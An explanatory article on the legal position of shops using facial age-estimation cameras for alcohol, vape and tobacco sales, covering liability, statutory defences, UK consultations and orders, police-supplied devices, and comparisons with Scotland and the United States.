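A camera that can release sales on its own therefore reduces illegal sales only if it makes attendants more reliable with the customers it sends them. There is good reason to think it could, because attendants would get fewer calls and nearly all of them would mean "ask for ID". If the failure rate after a call fell from 21 to 5 per cent, the total failure rate would drop to 6.8 per cent with the best algorithm and 12.4 per cent with the median one. RASG says compliance improved during the trials, but without published rates we cannot tell whether the improvement was nearly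 that large.

### Do staff defer to the device?

The gain depends on staff acting on a red light, and there is some sign that they do. The owner of a gin bar told Computer Weekly that younger employees can feel uncomfortable asking for ID, and that the device gives them the confidence to ask and to refuse a sale. Innovative Technology's product manager said much the same about till operators. Both had reasons to praise the product, but the explanation is plausible, especially if many failures happen because staff are reluctant to ask.

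Deferring to a green light is riskier. In the Bestway shops, the operator could still ask for ID after the unit turned green, but the Home Office's account does not record how often anyone did. At a supermarket self-checkout, the attendant has little occasion to ask, because the till has already allowed the sale and nothing prompts them to look up.

Clapp and Martell's findings on simpler machines are somewhat reassuring. When the Californian tills failed to flag alcohol, on about 9 per cent of visits, staff still asked for ID 90 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as when the till did flag it. The attendants were evidently watching the customers as well as the screen, although this finding comes from only about 20 purchases. Eye contact mattered more than the flag, cutting the odds of a missed check by 79 per cent. Attendants may make less eye contact if the camera frees them to do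 other jobs.

The results for ID scanners are less encouraging. Intouch Insight's *Age Verification Study 2025* (2025) found that 19 per cent of employees in American test purchases that year scanned the ID without checking that the photograph matched the customer. The share was the same in 2024, although scanning had since become more common.

Even careful staff find it hard to compare a customer's face with an ID photo. Robertson and Burton, in *Checking ID-cards for the sale of restricted goods*, describe matching unfamiliar faces as "highly error-prone", and found that a checker's decision about age biases their decision about whether the face matches. A camera can correctly refer a 17-year-old to an attendant, who may still sell her wine if she shows her older sister's driving licence.

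## Who is liable when an under-age customer is let through?

In England and Wales, the shop would almost certainly be liable, not the software vendor. The *Licensing Act 2003* makes it an offence for a person to sell alcohol to anyone under 18, and the vendor sells only software. The seller has several defences, but Parliament wrote them with a human seller in mind, and they are hard to apply when a camera judges the customer's age.

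### The offence and who commits it

Liability under section 146 of the Act is strict. As Roy Light explained in *Criminal liability for under age sales* (Licensing Review, 2006), the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the seller knew the customer's age. The seller has to prove a defence on the balance of probabilities. Light thought a defendant might challenge this under the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights.

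A supermarket sale has two likely sellers, the company that owns the alcohol and the employee who carries out the sale. Walsh and Gold argue in *A drink at the last chance saloon* that both commit the offence, and that the company does so even if the employee broke its rules. They think the offence is unlikely to extend to the personal licence holder, who authorises sales, or to the designated premises supervisor, who usually runs the shop from day to day. Neither role makes its holder the owner of the alcohol, though either person could be guilty of helping with an unlawful sale.

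A company can also make a sale without any employee taking part. In 2008 the London borough of Merton had children make eight test purchases from cigarette machines in pubs. The machines' operator argued that the ordinary offence of selling tobacco to a child did not cover machine sales. The High Court disagreed in *London Borough of Merton v Sinclair Collis* (2010), holding that "person" includes a company and that a sale by machine is a sale by the owner of the goods. The case concerned a different Act, but the reasoning applies easily to wine sold at a self-checkout.

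The operator wanted to argue that a child who ignored the adults-only notice on the machines was taking the cigarettes rather than buying them. The court left that argument open. A shop whose till displays "over-18s only" might try the same argument, though accepting it would make the offence very easy to avoid.

### What the shop stands to lose

| Offence or power | Who faces it | Most severe outcome |
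|---|---|---|
| Selling to a person under 18 | Owner of the alcohol; employee who makes the sale | Unlimited fine |
| Knowingly allowing such a sale | Anyone working there with authority to stop it | Unlimited fine |
| Persistent selling | Premises licence holder | Unlimited fine; alcohol sales suspended for up to three months |
| Closure notice | Premises licence holder | No alcohol sales for up to 14 days |
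| Licence review | Premises licence holder | Loss of the licence |
| Buying, or trying to buy, while under 18 | The customer | £1,000 fine |

The fine for a single sale is at level 5, the top of the standard scale. Level 5 meant £5,000 when Light wrote, but it has had no upper limit since March 2015. Police can instead issue a penalty notice, which was £80 in 2006.

Under section 147A of the Act, persistent selling means two unlawful sales on the same premises within three consecutive months, even if both are to the same person. A busy shop with a camera could reach that number without noticing. In the earlier example of a shop using idemia-002, 10,000 attempts to buy led to about two illegal sales, and a large supermarket may well handle 10,000 alcohol purchases in three months.

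A senior police officer or trading standards inspector with good evidence of persistent under-age selling can issue a closure notice under section 169A, which offers the shop a temporary ban on alcohol sales as an alternative to prosecution. The proposed ban lasts between 48 and 336 hours, starting at least 14 days after the notice. If every licence holder accepts, the ban discharges all criminal liability for the alleged offence. Otherwise, the case can go to trial.

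Losing its licence would probably cost a supermarket more than the fine. Anyone can ask the licensing authority to review the licence, and the authority can then add conditions, remove the premises supervisor, suspend the licence for up to three months or revoke it. According to the Home Office's *Revised Guidance issued under section 182 of the Licensing Act 2003* (2025), the authority can act even where crime occurred despite the licence holder's best efforts, so a shop with a successful defence in court may still lose its licence. The guidance does suggest leniency when two sales happen in quick succession because, for example, a new cashier ignored the shop's policy. A shop might deserve similar leniency for sales caused by a faulty software update if it caught the fault quickly.

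Test purchases would miss many of a camera's mistakes. Under the code of practice that Light described, test purchasers had to be at least 18 months below the age limit, so for alcohol they could be no older than 16 and a half. In NIST's tests, the algorithm idemia-002 passed 17-year-olds at more than twice the rate of 16-year-olds. A shop could therefore do well in test purchases while letting through a much larger share of 17-year-olds, the under-age customers most likely to try to buy alcohol.

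Using the camera might also be an offence in itself. Section 136 covers selling alcohol outside the terms of the licence, and in 2003 the maximum penalty was six months' imprisonment, a £20,000 fine or both. If the government is right that shops may not use age estimation for alcohol, prosecutors might try bringing this charge even where every customer was an adult.

### Testing the defences on one sale

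Suppose a 17-year-old scans a bottle of wine at a self-service till and looks into the camera. The software estimates she is 26, and the sale goes through without any employee looking at her. The company owns the wine, so it has sold alcohol to a child. The attendant probably did not make the sale, and cannot have *knowingly* allowed a sale they did not notice.

A seller charged over its own conduct must prove that it believed the customer was 18 or over. It must also prove either that it took all reasonable steps to establish her age or that nobody could reasonably have suspected from her appearance that she was under 18.

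**Belief.** A company's beliefs are ordinarily those of its staff. In *Tesco Stores Ltd v Brent London Borough Council* (1993), a case about an age-restricted video, the court attributed an employee's knowledge of the buyer's age to the company. Here no employee formed any view of the girl. The shop could argue that its managers believed anyone the software placed at 25 or above was an adult, and therefore believed that she was. But the Act requires a belief about the age of "the individual", and no manager knew she existed. If an attendant had seen "26" on a screen and believed it, this part of the defence would be much easier to prove. No court has decided whether a machine's estimate can be the basis for the required belief when nobody sees it.

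The Home Office maintained in its 2023 impact assessment that the Act requires a person to decide whether a customer is old enough. Section 146 does not state this explicitly, and the department acknowledges in its own licensing guidance that interpreting the Act is a matter for the courts. Still, a shop would take a considerable risk by assuming that the Home Office is wrong.

Under the Act, a seller can be sure of having taken all reasonable steps only by asking for evidence of age and receiving evidence that would have convinced a reasonable person, such as a passport. Robert Botkai wrote in Forecourt Trader that asking for digital proof of age will be another way to show reasonable steps. A shop might argue that its screen asked the customer for evidence and that the customer's face supplied it, but this would stretch the Act's wording a long way.

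A shop that didn't take the safe route could still have a defence, because section 146 doesn't say that a seller must ask for evidence in order to have taken all reasonable steps. The shop could point out that good software probably judges teenagers' ages better than most staff do. But that wouldn't show that it took every reasonable step, since an attendant a few metres away could also have glanced at her. It would also be hard to persuade magistrates that using a method the government says shops may not use was a reasonable step. The argument would be a good deal stronger if the law changed to permit the method.

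Light called the defence that the buyer looked old enough "difficult and dangerous", because the court already knows that she was under age. A software estimate of 26 is some evidence that a 17-year-old buyer looked older than she was, but poor lighting or a software fault could also have produced it. Estonian alcohol sellers on average took 17-year-olds for 20 or 21, but such a mistake is no defence if even a more suspicious person could reasonably have doubted that the buyer was 18.

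A seller charged because of "the act or default of some other person" has a different defence, that it exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. Shops have used this defence when a cashier made the mistake. In *Davies v Carmarthenshire County Council* (2005), which Light describes, the till beeped at restricted products, displayed the latest acceptable date of birth and made the cashier answer a question about the customer's age. The High Court held that the magistrates had overlooked matters that should have been enough to establish the defence, and one judge gave particular weight to how the till worked.

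However, an estimator is not a "person", so the shop would have to blame someone, perhaps the attendant for not watching or the vendor for supplying bad software. If nobody was at fault and the software made one of its expected errors, the shop may have to rely on the defences based on its own conduct. The courts haven't settled this either.

Even if due diligence is available as a defence, a retailer must do more than install a good system. In *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010), two 15-year-olds bought a utility knife from a corner shop with a clean record of about 35 years. The shop had warning signs, some staff training and a book for refused sales, but the signs were home-made, nobody recorded the training and staff often left the book incomplete. The High Court held that an employer must also maintain its precautions, make sure staff follow them and keep them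 adequate to the risk. The knife law requires "all reasonable precautions" as well as due diligence, so it is somewhat stricter than the alcohol law.

To prove due diligence, a shop using facial age estimation would want records of who chose the challenge age, how often its own tills passed under-age testers, and what it checked after each software update. Due diligence would be very hard to prove if the vendor reported a new way to fool the camera and the shop left the system running.

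The rules on persistent selling, in section 147A, are stricter and include no due diligence defence. A seller has reasonable grounds for believing that a customer is an adult only if the customer produced convincing evidence of age when asked, or if nobody could reasonably have suspected that they were under 18. An estimate alone meets neither condition, unless a court accepts a face as evidence. A shop could conceivably persuade a court that using the camera was a reasonable step for one sale, but still be guilty of persistent selling after a second.

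### Who authorises a sale at a self-checkout?

Every alcohol sale in a licensed shop needs the authority of a personal licence holder, who can authorise staff to sell and need not be in the building. The Home Office recommends giving this authorisation in writing, naming the employees, specifying what they may do, and checking on them reasonably often. An attendant who approves a sale at a self-checkout does so under the licence holder's authority.

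When the till releases a sale automatically, no employee exercises that authority. The shop would probably argue that the licence holder authorised all sales at those tills by approving the system and its settings. The guidance covers only the authorisation of people, and leaves the courts to decide from the evidence whether anyone gave authority. A written record of which tills release alcohol, at what challenge age and under whose supervision would be useful evidence.

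The Act does not require a certain number of attendants per till. OfDIA's rule against completely unsupervised self-checkouts concerns digital proof of age, but the duties behind it, to prevent proxy purchases and refuse drunk customers, would still apply if a camera estimated the customer's age. One attendant watching eight tills presumably meets the requirement. It is less clear whether an attendant watching the tills on a screen in a back office would meet it.

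A shop also cannot apply its compulsory age policy if nobody looks at the customers. The policy applies to customers who appear under 18 to the "responsible person", such as the licence holder or the premises supervisor.

Retailers cannot excuse themselves by saying they had no chance to judge the buyer's age. The cigarette-machine operator in Merton made that complaint, and the judge answered that companies selling by machine had "deprived themselves of the opportunity". Parliament had already passed a ban on cigarette vending machines.

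An employee under 18 may sell alcohol in a shop only if a responsible person specifically approves each sale. A 17-year-old attendant therefore could not deal alone with customers the camera refers to staff.

### Passing the loss to the vendor

A contract can require the technology vendor to compensate the shop for an illegal sale, but the shop remains guilty of the offence. The Home Office said in its impact assessment that it preferred to leave liability to such contracts, and OfDIA expects licence holders to sign them with providers of digital proof of age.

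The simplest clause is an indemnity, under which the vendor repays the shop's losses whenever the software lets a minor through. Vendors have good reason to refuse, because every estimator lets some minors through. They would more readily promise an error rate, such as letting through no more than 2 per cent of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25, but one illegal sale would not show that the vendor had broken that promise. If the shop tested the till with 50 different 17-year-olds, it would need at least four to be let through to show, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that the true rate was above 2 per cent.

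The retailer and the vendor may also disagree about why the system let the customer through. The vendor could blame light from a window behind the customer, or a manager who lowered the challenge age to shorten the queue. If the system deletes each image immediately, nobody can check. The contract should therefore specify who controls the settings and require the vendor to log the estimate, the software version and the challenge age for each sale. The vendor can log all three without keeping the image.

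A retailer may be unable to recover some losses from the software vendor. English courts can refuse on public policy grounds to make one party pay another's criminal fine, though they have more reason to allow recovery when the offender was not at fault. A claim for trade lost during a licence suspension is more likely to succeed, but vendors usually cap their liability, and a few weeks without alcohol sales could cost a supermarket far more than it pays for the software.

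### What respondents wanted in 2024

The government asked in 2024 how the Act should deal with responsibility if shops used digital identities and other technology. The Home Office's summary of responses gives these results:

| Preferred approach | Share |
|---|---|
| Add duties for providers of faulty or inaccurate technology | 36% |
| Leave the Act alone, so that licence holders commit the offences and contracts cover the provider's errors | 26% |
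| Require licence holders to keep the technology accurate and working | 22% |
| Other | 16% |

Some respondents who chose "other" wanted duties on both the provider and the licence holder. The question covered digital identities as well as age estimation, and the consultation drew only 251 complete responses, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion on facial age estimation at tills.

There is a good case for making the vendor liable, the most popular answer, since only the vendor can improve the software. But Parliament would have to define "inaccurate". A digital identity service that reports the wrong date of birth has failed, whereas an estimator that places one in fifty 17-year-olds above 25 may be working as well as any on the market. A duty on vendors would therefore need a maximum error rate, measured at a stated age and challenge age. The problem with a duty on licence holders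 is that a small shop can clean the camera and fix the lighting but cannot easily measure a 2 per cent error rate.

The government has in effect chosen not to change the offence to account for digital proof of age. Botkai notes that section 146 has not changed, and ACS tells its members that they remain responsible for making sure every alcohol sale is lawful.

### Tobacco, vapes and California

The maximum fine for selling tobacco to a person under 18 was £2,500 at the time of the Merton case, and Parliament set the same maximum for vapes when it introduced their age limit in 2015. That is much lower than the maximum for alcohol, and the rules on repeat offending were also looser. A court could bar a shop from selling tobacco for up to a year only after three offences in two years.

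The tobacco defence also suited age estimation by camera better, because the seller had to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, but did not have to show a belief about the customer or blame another person. The legislation behind the 2027 tobacco ban may make the position clearer still. When the House of Lords debated it in February, it gave ministers the power to specify methods of age verification by regulation. Lord Moylan wanted any such regulations to need Parliament's approval, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 24th February 2026* (2026). If ministers specify face estimation, a tobacco seller could rely on that in its defence, an option alcohol sellers lack.

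California avoids much of the problem by forbidding shops to sell alcohol at self-checkouts, so a cashier has to be present for every alcohol sale. Selling alcohol to anyone under 21 is a misdemeanour, and the state can revoke a shop's licence after three violations in 36 months, which is more lenient than the English rule on repeat sales. A seller who asked for identification, was shown a document that looked genuine and relied on it has a defence.

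### When the shop refuses an adult

If the software estimates a 30-year-old's age as 23 and she has left her driving licence at home, she has very little legal recourse when the shop refuses the sale. Goods on a shelf are an invitation to customers to make an offer, which the shop can decline. If she has already paid, she can ask for a refund, but if the till stopped the sale before payment, there was no contract to break. She can complain to the manager, although RASG tells managers not to overrule a request for proof. She may have a claim if the refusal was discriminatory or the shop misused her data, but not for an ordinary mistake about her age.

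An adult who is wrongly refused wine can, in practice, only respond by proving her age. Since 15 September 2026 she can do this with her phone if the shop accepts registered digital proof. If she can't prove her age, the shop loses the sale of a bottle. Selling to someone under age could lead to an unlimited fine or the loss of the shop's licence, so a cautious retailer has good reason to set the challenge age high.

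## Where may a shop lawfully rely on a face estimate?

A high challenge age reduces illegal sales, but it does not help a shop that may not lawfully rely on the estimate. Whether a shop may do so depends on the country and the product. The table gives the legal position in December 2026.

| Where | Product | Can a face estimate release the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Alcohol | The government says no; the licensing condition does not mention estimation |
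| England and Wales | Vapes and nicotine products | Probably, if the shop can show that it took all reasonable steps |
| England and Wales | Tobacco, from 1 January 2027 | As for vapes, but for fewer customers every year |
| Scotland | Alcohol | Doubtful |
| United States | Cigarettes | No |
| California | Alcohol | No, because self-checkouts may not sell it |
| Germany | Alcohol | Arguably yes |
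| Netherlands | Alcohol | Only if the customer is unmistakably old enough |
| France | Alcohol and tobacco | No, going by the wording of the law |

Most of these laws were written for a human seller, so several of the answers are less certain than a short entry suggests.

### The condition on proof of age

Every licence to sell alcohol in England and Wales carries a mandatory condition on proof of age. *The Licensing Act 2003 (Mandatory Licensing Conditions) (Amendment) Order 2014* (2014) sets out the wording for physical documents. The licence holder must make sure the premises have an age verification policy, and the designated premises supervisor must make sure sales follow it. The policy applies to customers who "appear to the responsible person" to be under 18, or under a higher age set in the policy. If asked, these customers must produce "identification bearing their photograph, date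 of birth" and either a hologram or an ultraviolet feature before staff serve them.

The ultraviolet feature was added in 2014. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Licensing Act 2003 (Mandatory Licensing Conditions) (Amendment) Order* (2014) explains that some foreign passports and identity cards have no hologram, so their holders could not prove their age. That change and this year's change on digital proof both widened the range of documents a shop could accept. Neither dealt with the earlier step, in which somebody looks at the customer and decides whether to ask for proof of age. An age estimator would take over that earlier step.

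A face estimate clearly does not count as proof of age under this condition, because a face carries no date of birth. It is less clear whether the condition stops a shop from using an estimate to decide whom to ask for proof. A customer who looks 50 does not have to show any, and the condition does not specify how the responsible person should form a view of someone's age. But it does assume that a responsible person forms one, and nobody has done so if a till releases the wine while the attendant is looking elsewhere.

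The Home Office took a stricter view in its 2024 consultation paper. It wrote that the Act currently leaves no role for age assurance technology in alcohol sales, and that a person must decide whether the customer is old enough, "using physical identification". The last phrase cannot be literally right, since most adults buy wine without showing identification.

### The 2024 consultation

The government consulted between January and March 2024 on whether to change the rules. It received 251 complete responses, including some from licensing authorities, the drinks trade, police, technology companies and the public. The Home Office published the results that December, after a change of government.

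| Proposal | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept certified digital identities as proof of age | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Allow age estimation and other age assurance technology to assist | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Require a person to make the final decision where the technology suggests a customer may be under age | 68% | 20% | 13% |

The 56 per cent in favour of age estimation amounts to about 140 responses, some of them from companies that sell it. The question specified technology "certified against government-set standards", so respondents who said yes were not endorsing every product a shop might buy today.

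The question behind the 68 per cent figure covered only customers whom the technology had flagged as possibly under age, so the figure does not show support for having a person approve every sale. Someone could agree with it and still be happy for a camera to release a sale to a 50-year-old, which is how the supermarket trials worked.

Thirty-five per cent of respondents wanted a challenge age of 25, 21 per cent wanted 21, and 20 per cent thought the law should not set one. Another 16 per cent chose 18, but at that threshold an estimator with an average error of 2.6 years would let through almost half of 17-year-olds.

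The government accepted digital identities but refused age estimation. It said that it had not yet introduced a framework covering all age assurance technology, and that the framework for digital identities did not cover estimation. It therefore did not intend "at this time" to allow estimation for alcohol sales, and businesses could not use it even for tests. Opponents had raised concerns about accuracy, privacy and the effect on protected groups, but the government did not give any of these as its reason.

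The Home Office's *Guidance for responsible authorities* (2022), written for police and councils involved in the supermarket trials, had already raised this concern, calling strong national standards "paramount". An official standard might remove the objection, but a more accurate estimator would not. Even with a standard, ministers could find other reasons to refuse.

### What the 2026 Order allows

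The government kept its promise on digital identities. It laid a draft Order on 30 June 2026, both Houses approved it on 8 September, ministers signed it on 14 September, and it took effect the next day, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *Licensing Act 2003 (Mandatory Licensing Conditions) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026).

The Order lets shops and bars accept one new kind of proof, from a digital verification service (DVS) on the government's register. OfDIA's *Enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol age checks* (2026) sets out the conditions. The premises must be covered by an agreement with a registered provider. The service must have verified the customer's identity to a "medium level of confidence", a grade defined in the government's rules for these services. It must also confirm whether the customer meets the age threshold and that the information belongs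 to the person presenting it. This last requirement is meant to stop a 16-year-old from buying vodka with her sister's phone, and OfDIA's *How can a business be confident that a digital proof of age* (2026) covers it.

Shops don't have to accept digital proof, and some shops' licences may not allow it. TLT warned that the Order doesn't change the conditions in a shop's own licence. If a licence states that "the only forms of acceptable ID are" a passport and a driving licence, the shop has to get it varied before accepting digital proof. If the licence only lists types of ID that may be acceptable, no change is needed.

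OfDIA confirmed that, under the new rule, adults of any age may use digital proof, whether or not anyone has challenged them. A 50-year-old at a self-checkout could therefore confirm her age with her phone instead of waiting for an attendant to look at her. Retailers wanted much the same saving from cameras, but digital proof offers it only when customers have set up an app, and few did so in the 2022 trials.

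A face estimate cannot meet the Order's conditions. It does not verify an identity, and OfDIA says estimation services cannot be certified under the government's rules or appear on the register. The Association of Convenience Stores (ACS) has told its members the same.

A shop could easily get this wrong because some registered providers also sell age estimation, which their registration does not cover, and one device may offer both. Two days after the Order took effect, McConvey (2026), in *Luciditi integrates IDV into ITL MyCheckr to enable checks for UK alcohol*, reported that the identity company Luciditi had added identity verification to MyCheckr, an age estimation device from Innovative Technology (ITL). On the government's view, a shop with that device could use its digital proof of age for a wine sale, provided the service was registered, but could not use the age estimate.

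### The law and the government's reading of it

McConvey (2026), in *Home Office provides answers on using digital ID to prove age*, reported on 11 August 2026 that uncertainty remained in the industry over self-checkouts and facial age estimation. Six days later, OfDIA said that licence holders may not use other age assurance technology, "even for testing purposes".

That sentence states the government's reading of the law. Neither OfDIA's account of the Order nor *Digital proof of age for alcohol sales moves a step closer* (2026), a note by the licensing solicitors Poppleston Allen, mentions a clause that forbids estimation. The Order adds a form of proof, and OfDIA describes estimation as "outside the scope of these legislative changes". If shops may not use estimation, the reason has to come from the older law, either from the condition's reference to how a customer appears to a responsible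 person or from the Home Office's broader view that the Act requires a human decision.

The supermarket trials make the government's reading of the mandatory condition harder to defend. In 2022, five of the trials estimated customers' ages from their faces, under the same wording that the Home Office later said ruled this out. The Home Office's guidance for the trials required each applicant to explain how it would keep meeting the condition, and offered no relief from penalties for selling to children. If the trials did meet the condition, then it allows shops to use a camera backed up by staff, and the government changed its policy in 2024 without any change in the law.

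Another possible explanation is that the trials went ahead simply because everyone who could have objected had agreed not to. Every trial needed the agreement of the local police, trading standards and the licensing authority. The same guidance acknowledged that police, councils and prosecutors set their own enforcement policies, and that the existing rules might "hinder, prohibit or otherwise stifle" new technology.

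Licensing authorities must by law have regard to the guidance that the Home Office issues under section 182 of the Act. The government's blog post and consultation response do not have that status. The Home Office intended to update the guidance once the Order was in force. If the new version rules out estimation, authorities will have to take that into account when they review a licence, though only a court can decide what the Act means.

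The legal uncertainty is probably reason enough for a supermarket not to rely on face estimates. It might win in court, but it would be risking its alcohol licence to save its attendants some time.

### The devices that police give to shops

Police in Cumbria and Lancashire evidently take a different view, since they supply MyCheckr devices to bars and off-licences that fail test purchases, according to Asian Trader's *Cumbria and Lancashire police turn to MyCheckr to tackle underage sales*. Like ITL's unit in the 2022 trials, the device only advises the cashier. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *ITL age estimation tech extended into additional Bargain Booze stores* explains that the device shows a green light if no age check is needed and a red light if one is recommended.

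Scott Adams, a police sergeant in Cumberland, told the magazine that using the device shows a shop is "taking all reasonable steps". After a licence review over persistent illegal sales, an off-licence in Preston, Lancashire, must now use the device and check physical or digital proof of age for every alcohol sale. Its licence requires this even though the government says no shop may use the technology for alcohol. Ste Connolly, the Lancashire force's licensing officer, said the licence sets "very specific conditions" for the device's use.

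The police could defend this by distinguishing a prompt from a decision. MyCheckr does not accept anything as proof of age, and it cannot release a sale. A customer who gets a red light still has to show a passport or other valid proof, as the mandatory condition requires. Shops already use prompts that nobody considers unlawful, such as a till that beeps at a bottle of wine or displays the latest acceptable date of birth. The statutory guidance also treats the condition as a minimum. Pendle Borough Council's *Guidance issued under section 182 of the Licensing Act 2003* reproduces an extract under which a policy must "as a minimum" require proof from customers who appear to be under 18. A shop that asks more people for ID because of a red light exceeds that minimum.

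The government could reply that it considered this kind of device and refused it. The consultation described technology that flags a young-looking customer so that another person can check their age, and asked whether the law should let it "assist with age verification". The government answered in December 2024 that estimation could not be "part of the age verification process". OfDIA was just as broad in 2026, saying that estimation "cannot be used to support alcohol sales and supply". Deciding whom to ask for ID is part of checking ages, and a device that helps a cashier decide supports the sale.

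This reply shows what the government meant to refuse, but not that the law forbids it. The police have a good case for the red light on the wording of the condition, because a cashier who asks a customer for a passport has complied, whatever made her ask.

Relying on a green light is harder to defend. Suppose a shop's policy is Challenge 25, and a cashier thinks a customer might be 20 but sees a green light and sells without asking for proof of age. The shop has breached its policy, because the customer appeared to the cashier to be under 25. If the cashier relied on the light without looking at the customer, nobody formed the impression on which the condition depends, and the device's estimate in practice determined the sale, even though a person pressed the button.

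A shop could avoid most of the problem by letting the device add requests for ID but never remove them. The cashier would look at each customer first and ask for ID from anyone who seemed under 25. She would also ask anyone who got a red light, and would ignore green lights. Every customer whom the condition covers would still have to show proof. The device would then catch some teenagers whom a tired cashier misjudged, but it would save no staff time. This would suit an off-licence that has just failed a test purchase much better than a supermarket that wants shorter queues.

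The Preston licence may also require this, since the shop must combine the device with a proof-of-age check. Connolly's description does not make clear whether a customer who gets a green light still has to show proof. Either way, the shop should not unplug the device just because of OfDIA's blog post. Breaching a licence condition can be an offence, so it is safer to ask the licensing authority to change the condition.

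Sergeant Adams's claim about reasonable steps goes too far. A shop that buys the device can still be guilty if it sells to a 17-year-old, and the only step the Act treats as certain to be enough is obtaining convincing evidence of age. The device might still help the shop because police would find it awkward to prosecute it for using equipment they had told it to install, although a prosecutor or another authority could still take a different view.

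### Scotland and Northern Ireland

The 2026 Order and the government's statements about it cover only England and Wales. A shop in Scotland or Northern Ireland has to look at the licensing law there.

In Scotland, the mandatory condition requires a shop to take steps to establish a customer's age if it appears to the person selling the alcohol that the customer may be under 25. The challenge age must therefore be at least 25, and the test depends on how the customer looks to a seller. A supermarket could argue that an estimate of 40 shows that no such doubt arose, but this argument has the same weakness as in England, because no seller sees the customer at an unattended till. For customers who do look under 25, Scottish law lists the documents that count as evidence of age, and an estimate is not one of them. A prompt that only adds requests for ID should be easier to justify.

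Northern Ireland also has separate licensing legislation, which makes it an offence to sell alcohol to someone under 18. A retailer cannot assume that a system cleared for one part of the UK is lawful in the others. A chain with shops in Carlisle, in England, and Dumfries, in Scotland, would need legal advice for both countries and might need different till settings in each.

### Vapes and tobacco

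The alcohol condition does not apply to vapes or cigarettes, and the law on these gives shops more scope to use facial age estimation. Section 10 of the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* (2026) has made it an offence in England and Wales since 29 October to sell any vaping or nicotine product to a person under 18. The seller has a defence if it took the steps that ministers specify in regulations to verify the customer's age, or if it "otherwise took all reasonable steps" to avoid the offence. Section 1 provides the same two defences for tobacco from 1 January 2027.

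Neither defence requires a hologram or a human decision, so a shop may use a face estimate for a vape sale under this Act. But if it sells to a 17-year-old, it has to persuade a court that it took all reasonable steps. An estimate alone might not be enough, because the shop could also have had an attendant look at the buyer.

The regulations could make that harder or easier. The minister Sharon Hodgson told the Commons in March that they would set out how retailers may comply when they verify a customer's age (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both Houses will have to approve them. In February, Baroness Merron, the minister in the Lords, had said that the regulations would specify types of ID, including digital identities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If they list passports and digital proof but not face estimates, a prosecutor can ask why the shop did not use a listed method. If they include estimation,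 they will need to set a challenge age and probably a maximum error rate, or a shop could claim the defence with an estimator that passes half of all 17-year-olds.

Merron also said the government had no plans to make shops use age verification technology. She opposed Lord Udny-Lister's proposal for a fund to help retailers buy it. The Act provides an equivalent power to specify methods in Northern Ireland.

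A shop that copies a foreign system could break the law on **vending machines**. Since 29 October, it has been an offence in England and Wales for anyone managing premises to have a tobacco or vape vending machine available there. The definition includes any machine that dispenses the product "to a customer in connection with a sale", so the cigarette dispenser in the Estonian shop in Keila would almost certainly be illegal in Leeds, however accurate the camera. The definition also covers a machine from which a customer may buy such products, which might arguably include an ordinary self-checkout. A court would probably say that the customer buys from the shop and only pays at the till, but it would be sensible for staff to hand over the product.

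Shops in England will eventually need a licence to sell tobacco and vapes as well. The Act requires ministers to set up the scheme, and councils can impose a penalty of up to £2,500 on a shop that breaches a licence condition. If the scheme allows conditions on age checks, councils could forbid cameras or, as in Preston, require them in shops that have broken the law.

For now, a supermarket in England could lawfully use a camera's age estimate to approve the sale of a vape but not a bottle of wine. The till would have to apply the rule to each product. If a customer buys both, the scan saves no time because an attendant still has to come over to approve the wine.

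### A limit fixed by birth year

The tobacco ban for people born on or after 1 January 2009 never expires. WHO's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026) quotes the government's aim, which is that shops can never legally sell cigarettes to today's children. In effect the legal age, L, rises by one year every year:

L = current year − 2009, on 1 January

A fixed challenge age therefore gets weaker over time. The table uses the bell-curve model for an unbiased estimator with an average error of 2.6 years. It shows the chance that the oldest person barred from buying tobacco passes at a challenge age of 25, and the challenge age needed to restore today's seven-year margin.

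| 1 January | Age of oldest barred customer | Chance of passing at T = 25 | T for a seven-year margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18 | 1.6% | 25 |
| 2030 | 21 | 11% | 28 |
| 2032 | 23 | 27% | 30 |
| 2034 | 25 | 50% | 32 |
| 2037 | 28 | 82% | 35 |

The shop can raise T every year simply by changing a setting, but the estimator becomes less useful as a growing share of the customers who may still buy tobacco are close to the limit. Suppose that equal numbers of people of every age up to 71 would buy tobacco if they could. In 2027 a seven-year margin covers 7 of the 54 lawful ages, so even a perfect estimator sends 13 per cent of lawful customers for an ID check. That share rises to 23 per cent by 2050, when the youngest lawful customer is 41, and to 64 per cent by 2070. Real estimators would do worse, because their errors tend to be larger for older faces and the margin would have to grow.

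The underlying difficulty is that the law will eventually distinguish between people who look the same age. In 2040 a man born on 31 December 2008 may buy cigarettes and a man born the next day may not. Both will be 31, and no improvement in software will tell them apart by their faces. Software can't reliably separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds by their faces either, but a shop can use a wide margin at those ages with little inconvenience, because most tobacco buyers are much older. That will change as the barred group ages and a wide margin covers more of the lawful buyers.

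A passport is enough to check whether a customer may buy tobacco under the ban, because it gives a date of birth. Digital proof of age will be enough only if it confirms that the customer was born before 2009. Proof of being over 18 will be inadequate from the day the ban starts, because someone born on 1 January 2009 turns 18 that day. Cameras that estimate age would therefore be useful for tobacco sales for only a limited time, but they would remain as useful as ever for vapes, where the age limit stays at 18.

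### The United States

Federal tobacco law in the United States ties the duty to check ID to the customer's real age. Since 30 September 2024, Food and Drug Administration rules have required retailers to check photo ID for every tobacco buyer under 30, up from under 27, although the legal age to buy is 21. A British shop that sells wine to a 23-year-old who looks 30 has usually done nothing wrong, but an American shop that sells cigarettes to a 28-year-old without checking her ID has broken the rule.

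This makes a face estimate much less useful. With T set at 30, the estimator in the model above would pass 44 per cent of customers aged 29 and a half, and each of those sales would be a violation. To reduce that figure to about 1 per cent, the shop would need a challenge age of around 37. A shop could rarely use an estimate for cigarettes anyway, because the same rules require it to sell them in a direct, face-to-face exchange without the help of an electronic or mechanical device, unless the premises never admit anyone under 21.

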